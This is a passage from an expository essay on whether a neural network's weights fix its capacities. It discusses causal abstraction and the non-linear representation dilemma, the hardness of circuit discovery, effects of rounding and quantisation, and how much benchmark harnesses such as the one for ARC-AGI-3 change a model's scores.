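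For (0, 1, 1, 0), the first hidden layer is (0, 1, 1, 0) and the second is (0, 0, 1, 1). The last product is −1.98, the ReLU replaces it with 0, and the network's answer is 1. In the circuit, both pairs differ, so B₁ = B₂ = 0 and C = 1. If the minus signs before 0.99 were plus signs, the output would be 1.98 and the network's answer would be 0, which is wrong.

We can prove that the network and the circuit agree on all sixteen inputs without trying each one. Let p = H₁ + H₂, which equals |x₁ − x₂|, and q = H₃ + H₄, which equals |x₃ − x₄|. Then Y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)). Since the inputs are binary, p and q are each 0 or 1. Y is therefore 0 if p and q are equal and 0.01 if they are not, as the three gates require.

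A lookup table would give the same sixteen answers, so we have to intervene to find out whether anything inside the network does what B₁ does in the circuit. Let the pair (H₁, H₂) stand for B₁, with equal activations meaning 1 and unequal ones meaning 0. To set B₁ to 1 in the network, we set H₁ and H₂ to (0, 0), the values they take when the first pair matches, and run the later layers as usual. In the circuit, we fix B₁ at 1.

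| Input | Intervention | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Y | Network's answer | B₁, B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1, 1) | none | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | none | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1, 1) | B₁ set to 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | B₁ set to 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |

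The intervention reverses both answers, as the circuit predicts. But the network corresponds to the circuit only for values of H₁ and H₂ that some input can produce. No input produces (1, 1), because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ cannot both be positive. Setting H₁ and H₂ to (1, 1) also makes them equal, but on the input (0, 1, 1, 1) it gives Y = 0.02, so the network answers 0 when the circuit answers 1. Researchers mostly test this correspondence with interchange interventions, which copy a value from the network's run on another input.

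The example also shows that a capacity's base depends on the conditions stated for the capacity. With binary inputs, K₃ and K₄ are unnecessary, because without them Y is |p − q|, which is still zero exactly when p and q are equal. They are needed once inputs can be fractional. For (0, 1, 0, 0.5), where both pairs differ, the full network's output is 1, which is correct, but without K₃ and K₄, Y is 0.5 and the output is 0. Even the full network fails if one difference is more than 199 times the other, as in (0, 1, 0, 0.001).

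### Different weights with the same function

Exchanging units or rescaling them leaves the output of any network of this kind unchanged, as it did in the carry network. If we exchange two units of a hidden layer together with their incoming and outgoing weights, every sum in the next layer has the same terms in a different order. The gate network has two hidden layers of four units each. The units in each layer can be ordered in 24 ways, so 24 × 24 = 576 different sets of weights compute the same function.

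Scaling gives infinitely many more weight settings that compute the same function. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c multiplies its activation by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c cancels the change. A negative c does not work, since ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z). On a digital computer the number of settings is finite, and rounding can cause tiny differences unless c is a power of two.

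These changes preserve the network's organisation as well as its function, whereas two networks that learned a task separately may differ in both weights and organisation. After such a change, though, the organisation may be in different positions. Suppose we exchange H₁ with H₃. The unit now in third position computes x₁ − x₂, so positions 2 and 3 now stand for B₁. Anyone still intervening on positions 1 and 2 would conclude that the network no longer contained the gate. To recognise the same algorithm in different networks, we need to be able to choose which internal states count as which variables in each one, but it is difficult to decide how much freedom to allow in that choice.

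### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to say exactly when a network implements an algorithm. They treat both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a function for each variable that computes its value from other variables. The gate network N has thirteen variables and the circuit A has seven. Run(N) stands for the values that all of N's variables take when the model runs, and Nᵢ for the network after an intervention i. We also need a map τ that translates states of the network into states of the circuit, and a map ω that translates interventions. The requirement is that

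τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(A with ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same state as translating the intervention and then running the circuit. Changing an input counts as an intervention too, so the condition includes ordinary agreement in the answers.

In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own separate group of variables in the network. B₁ has the group {H₁, H₂}, B₂ has {H₃, H₄}, and C has {Y}. The second hidden layer belongs to no group, because no variable of the algorithm corresponds to it. The map τ sets B₁ and B₂ according to whether the activations in their groups are equal, and C according to whether Y is zero. Supervenience alone does not require interventions at the two levels to match.

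Trained networks often don't store different variables in separate groups of units, because training tends to spread information over many units. Suppose that a layer stores the differences p and q as the two activations (p + q)/√2 and (q − p)/√2. Neither activation equals p or q, but rotating the two axes by 45 degrees recovers both. To change p alone, we rotate, replace p, and rotate back. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on this task, researchers found no groups of units that matched the gates directly, but found the three-gate algorithm after a rotation.

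A translation re-describes a system in new variables without losing any information. A rotation is one kind, but others are much stranger. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the same task. Its variable D₁ compares a₁ with a₂, as B₁ does, but no later step uses the result. Its variable D₂ computes the final answer from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. We can re-describe this circuit in the variables of the three-gate one by setting B₁ to D₁, and B₂ to 1 if D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. For (0, 1, 1, 1), both D₁ and D₂ are 0, so B₂ is 1, which is correct because the second pair matches. The translation is reversible, because comparing B₁ with B₂ gives back D₂.

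Interventions on the three-gate circuit can also be translated to the second circuit, but awkwardly. To set B₁ to 1 in the second circuit, we must fix D₁ at 1 and also replace the function that computes D₂ with a gate that compares only a₃ and a₄. The circuit then gives the same outputs as the three-gate circuit with B₁ set to 1. So under the formal definition, a system that never uses its comparison of the first pair implements an algorithm that depends on that comparison. Many people would say that a child who solved the task this way was not using the three-gate algorithm. To match that judgment, the definition would have to exclude translations of this kind.

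### When every algorithm fits

The function that says which internal states count as which variables is the alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens if it can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that does the task. The assumptions are:

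- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends, as is true of texts.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer, so the network never discards information about its input.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would lead the rest of the network to give it.
- The network is wide and deep enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
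- The network gives the right answer to every input.

The fifth assumption restricts the theorem to algorithms for the task the network performs. The theorem implies that a network for comparing pairs implements every algorithm for comparing pairs, however differently those algorithms work. It does not imply that the network also implements an algorithm for addition.

The proof constructs the alignment map layer by layer. We can illustrate its main step with the sixteen inputs of the gate task, numbering each input by reading it as a binary numeral, so that (0, 1, 1, 1) is 7 and (0, 0, 1, 1) is 3. If a network meets all five assumptions, its activations differ for every input, so an alignment map can turn the activations for input 7 into the list (7, 7, 7, …), those for input 3 into (3, 3, 3, …), and so on. We then treat the first entry as B₁ and the second as B₂, and look up their values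 in a table. For example, B₁ is 1 for every number whose first two binary digits match.

An intervention runs the network on input 7 but replaces the first entry with the one from input 3, which gives (3, 7, 7, …). No input produces this mixture, so the map can turn it back into any activations not yet in use. According to the table, B₁ is now 1 and B₂ is 1, so the algorithm's answer is 1. By the third assumption, some activations make the network answer 1, and the proof assigns the mixture to those. It then does the same for every other mixture. Unused activations never run out, because there are only countably many mixtures, while the activations that lead to a given answer are as numerous as the real numbers.

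The correct answers after interventions thus come from how the map is constructed. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be capable of giving each answer. The second assumption, that inputs stay distinct, is therefore important, and the gate network breaks it. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both give (0, 0, 0, 0) in the first hidden layer, so no map can recover a₁ from that layer, which rules out any algorithm that keeps a copy of a₁ there.

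Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights keep their inputs distinct with probability one if activations are real numbers of unlimited precision. Computers store activations with limited precision, and a single 16-bit activation has at most 65,536 possible values, so it could not hold a separate code for every possible text. The theorem therefore applies to idealised networks, and experiments are needed to find out whether real networks behave similarly.

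### Maps fitted to networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues trained alignment maps of increasing complexity and measured their interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The simplest map left the activations unchanged, a linear map could rotate or reflect them, and the most complex maps were reversible neural networks.

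Their first task was to compare pairs of objects, each a list of four numbers. The three-layer network answered more than 99% of its test items correctly. With linear maps, the accuracy for the three-gate algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which suggested that the comparisons of single pairs were no longer separately available there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The algorithm's apparent location in particular layers therefore depended on the choice of map.

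They also repeated the test on an untrained network with random weights, where the most complex map reached more than 80% accuracy. In the trained network, accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map for one algorithm, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Further tests suggested that the information was present but the maps were too small to use it. This case therefore does not refute the theorem, but it does show that a map that exists in theory may be hard to find.

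The second task used language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Each prompt describes two people, one of whom gives something away, and stops before the recipient's name. For "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 and 410 million weights learned the task. With non-linear maps, however, the algorithm aligned perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. It also aligned, less accurately, with the trained models with 31 and 70 million weights, which cannot do the task.

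In the largest model, which began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training. Accuracy with a linear map followed the model's own performance much more closely.

These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network does its task. They are possible because the alignment map is a trained network, so it can learn the task and, during an intervention, supply activations that lead to the right answer. High accuracy with a flexible map is therefore poor evidence that the model alone has a capacity, since the model and the map may only have it together.

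If we allowed every map, the levels between weights and function would lose much of their purpose. Any two networks that met the assumptions and gave the same answers would implement exactly the same algorithms, so we could no longer use those algorithms to distinguish a network that compares each pair from one that has memorised the answers.

### Triviality arguments and replies

The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, had already raised this problem. They argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, almost anything implements almost any computation. For example, a cup of tea passes through different temperatures as it cools. If we map the first temperature to the starting state of an adding machine working on 7 + 5, the next to its second state, and so on, then by that standard the tea has computed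 12.

The usual reply is that the tea would not have reached 13 if the problem had been 7 + 6. An adding machine would have, so a physical system implements a computation only if it would also have given the right results for other inputs and other internal states. David Chalmers added in 1996 that each part of the machine's states must correspond to a part of the physical system, with matching causal relations. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues is harder to answer this way, because its alignment maps preserve the parts of the algorithm and give the right result for other inputs and after interchange interventions. Geiger and colleagues therefore call it an even stronger triviality argument than the older ones.

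One reply is to restrict the maps, most often to linear ones. This rules out the construction in the proof, and researchers have some reason to think networks store much of their information linearly. Later layers begin by taking weighted sums, so they can easily use information in that form. Researchers have used linear maps to locate variables for arithmetic, factual recall and syntax in language models.

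Allowing only linear maps could still exclude something real. Small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, can store it in a clearly non-linear form. Sutter and colleagues also classify the circular arrangement of the days of the week in language models as non-linear, but Geiger and colleagues describe such features as linear with more than one dimension, and know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear map. Linear maps also do not remove the problem completely, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task. Sutter and colleagues call the choice a dilemma, because linear maps may miss part of what a network does and unrestricted maps find whatever one looks for.

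Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm if there is any suitable map, but they deny that every true claim of this sort explains much. Someone who says that a network uses the three-gate algorithm usually wants to predict what it will do with untested inputs. A child who has learned the task with shapes and faces, and who can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, should succeed with arrows too if she is using the algorithm. If she fails, she was probably doing something narrower.

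The gate network shows how this requirement separates good maps from bad ones. The input (0.3, 0.3, 0.8, 0.1) has no serial number in the table of sixteen, so a map that works by looking up serial numbers can't be applied to it. The rule that B₁ is 1 when H₁ and H₂ are equal still applies, and it gives B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0. With these values the circuit outputs 0, and so does the network, whose Y = 0.007 counts as 0.

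Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the name-completion task. The maps did well on new prompts with names seen in training, but their accuracy was low when the names were also new. Ordinary held-out examples are therefore too weak a test, and the new examples must differ from the old ones in ways that should not matter to the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues cite more favourable evidence from Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how models would handle variants of a task. In one task, the model judges whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant changes the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

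Generalisation is a matter of degree, so this reply holds only to a degree. The three-gate algorithm fits the gate network perfectly on binary inputs, but not on fractions where one difference is far larger than the other. A more complicated algorithm with an exception for those cases would fit perfectly, but most people would still prefer the simple one and call those cases mistakes. Geiger and colleagues point out that to say an internal state misrepresents something, we have to prefer a simpler description to a more accurate one. So which algorithm a network "really" uses depends partly on what we want to predict, although the outcome of every test still depends only on the network.

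### More than one circuit

Several explanations may meet even strict standards. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that more than one algorithm can be causally aligned with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. With a small change, the gate network illustrates both findings.

Suppose we remove K₃ and K₄, which are not needed for binary inputs, and add a copy of K₁ with the same incoming and outgoing weights. The network's answers do not change. If we then delete either K₁ or its copy, the network still answers all sixteen inputs correctly. It therefore contains two circuits of the same size that are each sufficient for the capacity, and there is no more reason to attribute the capacity to one than to the other.

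If we delete the copy again, Y = K₁ + K₂. For binary inputs, K₁ is 1 if only the first pair differs, and K₂ is 1 if only the second pair differs. A researcher who intervened on these two units would find a perfect match with a different algorithm, which checks for each of these cases and outputs "yes" if neither holds. A researcher who intervened on the first hidden layer would find the three gates. These two accounts are compatible, since they describe successive layers and we could join them into one longer algorithm. Two accounts that assigned different variables to the same layer, as in the example with D₁ and D₂, would be harder to combine.

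Such results are compatible with supervenience, because the weights determine how many circuits suffice and which algorithms fit under a given class of maps. They undermine the assumption that a capacity must have a single mechanism, so that finding one circuit rules out the rest. One good circuit may be enough for prediction or control, but someone who wants to remove a capacity by deleting its circuit needs to know about the other circuits that suffice for it.

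### The cost of finding a circuit

We could find the circuits of the gate network by testing every subset of its hidden units. The eight units have 256 subsets, and testing each subset on sixteen inputs takes 4,096 runs. Only four subsets give the correct output for every input, namely the full set and the three that leave out K₃, K₄ or both. A network with 300 hidden units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets, which is too many to test.

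A cleverer method might avoid the search. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) show how far we can hope for one. They study multilayer perceptrons, which are built from simple layers like those above and also form part of every transformer layer. One problem they consider is to take a network M, an input x and a number u, and find a circuit of at most u units that by itself gives the same output for x as the whole network, or report that none exists.

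They find that many versions of this problem are NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks. The hard versions are also hard to approximate, whether within a fixed margin, within any chosen ratio, or with high probability. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, had similarly argued that the search for circuits stays hard even if we remove every other obstacle. They relate this to the dispute over whether to study cognition from its implementation or from its functions.

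These results concern the worst case, so they do not rule out that trained networks have some regularity that makes their circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the worst case is the right place to start while so little is known about such regularities. They also note that current methods for finding circuits often disagree with each other and often return circuits that do not behave like the whole network.

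Part of the difficulty is that a circuit can be local, matching the network on some known inputs, without being global, matching it on all inputs. For (0, 1, 1, 1), the units H₂ and K₁ are enough to produce the gate network's output of 0. For (0, 1, 1, 0), the same two units also output 0, but the correct output is 1. A researcher who had tested only the first input could easily mistake these two units for the whole mechanism.

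Adolfi and colleagues show that an easier problem, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, can be solved efficiently. Such a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour and contains at least one unit that the behaviour depends on, though it may also contain superfluous ones. If the full network gives the right output and the network without its hidden units does not, then removing the units one by one in any fixed order must break the behaviour at some step. We can find such a step by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie, which takes about twenty runs for a network of a million units. A researcher can then stop the behaviour in the isolated circuit by removing one known unit, but still doesn't know the smallest sufficient circuit.

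Two networks with the same architecture and weights nonetheless have the same smallest circuit for any given input, whether or not anyone could ever compute it. Higher-level facts can supervene on low-level ones however hard they are to derive. We should therefore expect that, for some models, we will know every weight and see from the answers that the model has a capacity, but still be unable to feasibly find the smallest part of the model that is enough to produce those answers.

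## Experiments that keep the weights fixed and change everything else

The calculations for the gate network treated its weights as exact numbers and stopped after one output. A real network runs on a computer that rounds most results, and software often feeds a model's outputs back to it as new inputs. If the weights alone determined a capacity, changing the rounding or that software would never remove it.

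### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, which works like scientific notation with a limited number of digits. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) explains that the common 32-bit format has 23 bits for the fraction, 8 for the exponent and one for the sign. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring numbers in this format are 8 apart, so 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000. As a result, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

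Each entry of a matrix product is a long sum, and because a chip rounds as it adds, the order of the terms can change the result. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines reported a test of this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, using Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion weights. The temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, was set to 0, so the model always took the token with the highest score. Thinking Machines gave it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and the other 8 said "New York City".

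The answers differ because a server handles requests from several users together, in a batch, and splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. The number of other people using the server therefore affects the rounding. A common explanation is that a chip's many processors finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines reject it for this case because a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time. They rewrote the operations that involve long sums so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a test with a smaller model, though, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the better of two versions of the fix, compared with 26 seconds normally.

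Identical weights and prompts thus guarantee identical text only if the arithmetic is also identical, so the supervenience base for the exact text must include the batch size. The change did not affect the model's knowledge of where Feynman was born, however, since Queens is part of New York City. A tiny rounding difference can change the next token only if the two best candidates have almost equal scores. If one is the right digit in a sum and the other is a wrong one, the model's answer could depend on how busy the server is. But a model that often came so close to choosing the wrong digit would not be adding reliably anyway.

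Small rounding differences during training can change the weights a model ends up with, even where such differences have little effect on what a finished model can do. Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding correct answers, using one program to generate the answers and another to update the weights. The two programs rounded differently, and without a correction the rewards collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly when both programs produced exactly the same numbers, or when a correction accounted for the difference.

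### A linear network that computes carries

Rounding can also give a network a capacity it lacks in exact arithmetic. The smallest positive number that the 32-bit format stores with full precision is m = 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 10⁻³⁸. Some software replaces anything closer to zero than m with zero.

A network with no ReLU can add two digits, multiply the sum by m, then by 0.1, and finally by 1/m. In exact arithmetic, it outputs a tenth of the sum, which is 0.9 for 4 and 5 and 1.2 for 7 and 5. A machine that rounds positive numbers smaller than m to 0 turns 0.9m into 0 but keeps 1.2m, so the outputs are 0 and 1.2. If we read any positive output as a carry, the network is right for every pair of digits. On a machine that keeps numbers smaller than m, as some do, the same weights give 0.9 for 4 and 5, which we would wrongly read as a carry, so the network computes carries only on the first machine.

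The proof that a network without non-linear steps cannot compute carries therefore holds only for exact arithmetic. OpenAI showed that training can exploit rounding. It used a network of three weight matrices, with no non-linear steps between them, to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. Backpropagation, the usual training method, uses the formulas of exact arithmetic to work out how each weight affects the error, so it cannot take account of the rounding. A network trained this way classified 94% of the training images and 92% of the test images correctly.

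OpenAI then scaled the activations down to the range where the rounding matters and trained the same architecture with evolution strategies, a method that tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that score better. Accuracy rose to more than 99% on the training images and 96.7% on the test images, a gain OpenAI attributes to the rounding. But the two networks differed in both weights and training method, so this comparison is less direct than the one between two machines running the same carry network. Running the second set of weights without the rounding would test this more directly.

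### Fewer bits per weight

Engineers often save memory by rounding a trained model's weights to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantisation. This does change the weights, but only by rounding them, so it shows how precise they must be for the model to keep a given capacity.

The carry network's first layer has the weights 1, −9 and −10. With 8 bits, we can store each as a whole number between −127 and 127, multiplied by a shared factor of 10/127, which gives the whole numbers 13, −114 and −127. With the output weights unchanged, the network outputs 0.24 when the digits sum to 9, 1.02 when they sum to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. Rounding the output to the nearest whole number always gives the right carry.

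With 4 bits, the whole numbers range from −7 to 7 and the factor is 10/7, so the three weights become 1, −6 and −7 times the factor. The network now outputs 1.43 whenever the digits sum to 7 or more, so apart from the scale of its output, it computes carries in base seven. This is wrong for 27 of the hundred pairs.

Trained language models show a similar pattern. In *Does Quantization Affect Models' Performance on Long-Context Tasks?*, Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025) tested five models on tasks with very long inputs or long answers. Rounding to 8 bits lowered accuracy by about 0.8% on average. The 4-bit methods lowered it much more, by up to 59% on tasks with long inputs, and the losses tended to be larger when the input was not in English. The losses also varied between models. On one task, the same 4-bit method barely harmed Qwen-2.5 72B but lowered Llama-3.1 70B's performance by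 32%.

How far we can coarsen a network's weights without losing a capacity depends on both the capacity and the model. A network could easily score well on short questions after losing a capacity that matters for long documents.

### Writing out intermediate steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of sequential steps for each token it writes, however long the prompt is. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that in one pass a transformer can compute only what a constant-depth threshold circuit can compute, provided the precision of the transformer's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the prompt's length. Each gate of a threshold circuit outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1. Constant depth means that a longer input may need more gates but not a longer chain of them.

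This limit does not rule out addition, even though a carry can travel through many columns, as in 9999 + 1. A column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right has digits that sum to 10 or more and every column in between has digits that sum to at least 9. A circuit can check this for all columns at once.

In one task, a ball is hidden under one of five cups, and a transformer must name the ball's final cup straight after reading a list of swaps. Probably no choice of weights lets a transformer of the kind Merrill and Sabharwal studied do this correctly for lists of every length. This would follow if circuits of constant depth cannot do the task, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

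A transformer that can write before it answers can instead write down the ball's position after each swap. Each position depends only on the previous one and the next swap, so every step takes a small, fixed amount of work. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved, under a mild assumption about the architecture, that transformers can solve any problem a machine with finitely many states can solve, including tracking the ball, in a number of steps proportional to the input's length. If the number of steps may grow as any polynomial in the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

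These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. They also concern inputs of unlimited length, so they don't rule out a model learning to follow ten swaps in a single pass. But if a model's weights do enable it to track the ball by writing down its positions, the model will succeed when the surrounding software lets it write them and fail when the software accepts only its first token as the answer.

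### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

The harness determines whether a model can write intermediate steps and how much of them it sees later. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games in which players receive no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by exploring (Chollet, 2026). The score measures efficiency as well as success. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* (2026), the benchmark squares the ratio of human actions to model actions, so a model that needs 100 actions for a level that takes a human 10 gets 1% for it. A score of 62.7% therefore doesn't mean that a model completed 62.7% of the games.

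On the day in September 2026 when OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra, the foundation behind the benchmark published the model's scores in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives them for each setting of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model writes to itself before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
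| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two figures that most reports quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column and come from different effort settings. The gap is 36 points when both are set to max and 45 when both are set to high. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences within the last column may be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large at every setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) points out that Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

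The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface. A model can carry its own visible notes forward, but the harness discards the reasoning behind them and drops the oldest turns when the conversation gets too long. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer designed to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and to replace old parts of the conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. Neither harness explains the games.

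GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, benefited from the same two features. It scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public games in the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that it scored 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI explains that in the official harness the model could see its past actions and brief notes but not the reasoning that led to them, so it had to work out the game again at every move.

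Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, tried to separate the effects of these features by testing Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games, where the gap between the harnesses was 63 points. Unlike the Provider Adapter, the Standard harness includes a sentence inviting the model to repeat anything worth remembering. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them recovered 86% of the gap with this sentence and 43% without it. In the version without the sentence, also sending the model its earlier reasoning recovered the remaining 57%. These percentages are rough because each configuration was run only once per game, but they suggest that written notes can provide much of the benefit of retained reasoning.

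A simpler test by Lencevicius shows why memory matters. A model sees a fact early in an episode and later needs it to choose among ten options. With the full history, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose correctly in all 200 episodes. When the harness dropped the turn containing the fact and the model couldn't look it up again, it chose correctly in 15 of 200, close to chance. When it could look the fact up, it was right in all 200. Anthropic's claude-haiku-5-5 also chose correctly every time it could look the fact up, but when it couldn't, it never chose an option and so scored zero.

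Once a fact has disappeared from a model's input and cannot be looked up, the model cannot do better than chance, whatever its weights. The weights matter before then, because a model can keep a fact in its input by repeating it. When Lencevicius added the sentence inviting notes, gpt-6-luna's success rose to 28.5%. Its notes held the fact in 21.5% of the episodes, and it used the fact in all of those.

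### Does the capacity belong to the model or to the whole system?

On one reading of these results, a capacity to play unfamiliar games belongs to the model and its harness together. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) defend a view close to this for long tasks in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They describe a running agent as a loop. At step t, the system has a complete state sₜ, including everything in its memory, but the model receives only c(sₜ), the part that the harness passes to it. The harness then carries out the model's action and updates the state. A score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and Zhang and colleagues think it is well defined only as a property of the combined agent.

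Zhang and colleagues give examples from programming tests, where the choice of harness can matter more than the choice between leading models. On SWE-bench Pro, which asks models to solve problems in real software projects, six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in one standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved from that harness to another. Adding a search tool reversed the ranking of two models. These models were closely matched, and they limit their thesis to such cases.

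But they go too far when they say that adaptation and recovery from errors are properties of the harness and not the model. In the Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. TNW calls this the like-for-like comparison. The harness was the same, so the difference must come from the models.

The other reading is that the model has a conditional capacity. Astra's success rate differs between the two harnesses, so its weights do not determine a single rate. They could still determine the function that assigns a success rate to every harness, if we also hold the arithmetic and the rules for choosing tokens constant. "Succeeds if given the Provider Adapter" would then describe Astra even while it was running in the Standard harness, just as sugar in a dry bowl is still soluble in water. On this reading, the harness is one of the capacity's stated conditions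 and, unlike the chemistry of Twin Earth, it affects behavior.

Both readings predict the same scores, so we could not decide between them by running Astra again. They differ in what "the capacity" refers to. The first suits someone choosing a finished product, who will use the model and harness together. The second is more useful for asking what the weights contribute, because we can hold H fixed and compare models.

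But a conditional capacity is evidence about the weights only if success in the given harness depends on them. A harness could ignore the model's outputs and play a stored solution to each game. Every model, including one with random weights, would then succeed "if given this harness". The flexible alignment maps of Sutter and colleagues had the same problem, since part of what they found in a network came from the map.

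The Decoder reports a result that suggests how to check this. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-built harness and scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The hand-made strategies did not transfer, so the first score is weak evidence that the model could work out new games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), Chollet similarly excludes harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, but accepts general-purpose settings that are open to every user and were not developed for it.

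By this standard, the Provider Adapter doesn't supply the answers. It helps Astra keep track of what it has found, but Astra still has to discover the rules and plan its moves. The Standard harness leaves more of the record-keeping to Astra, because ARC Prize wants to know whether a model can decide what to preserve in its notes. An unqualified claim that Astra "can learn new games" doesn't specify whether managing its own memory is part of the task, and we can't settle that by examining its weights.

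## Comparisons of different networks with the same performance

Swapping or rescaling units changes a network's weights but not how it works, so it doesn't show whether a capacity requires a particular organisation. Comparing networks trained separately on the same task is more informative, because they could learn different methods. Researchers have studied such networks most closely for modular addition, a task small enough to test on every possible input.

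### Clock arithmetic

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, the modulus. Clocks use p = 12, so 3 hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The paper used p = 59, so there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions.

Nanda and colleagues had already found a transformer that adds in much the way a clock does. Zhong and colleagues call its procedure the Clock:

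1. Place each number t on a circle at the point (cos wt, sin wt). The angle w is 360° × k/p for some whole number k. On an ordinary clock, k = 1 and w = 30°.
2. Add the angles of the two points, using the identities cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin(wa + wb) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)) and choose the highest.

On the clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°, so their points are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). Step 2 gives (0.87, 0.5), the point at 30°, where 1 is. The answer 1 gets a score of 1, and its neighbours 0 and 2 get 0.87.

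Step 2 multiplies one number that depends on the input by another. A layer that only multiplies its input by fixed weights cannot do this directly, but attention can, because it computes its mixing weights from the input. Zhong and colleagues therefore also trained transformers whose attention was held constant. These learned the task just as well with a procedure they call the Pizza:

1. Place the numbers on a circle, as before.
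2. Take the midpoint (x, y) of the two points.
3. Compute α = |x| − |y| and β = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2.
4. Give each possible answer c the score α cos wc + β sin wc and choose the highest.

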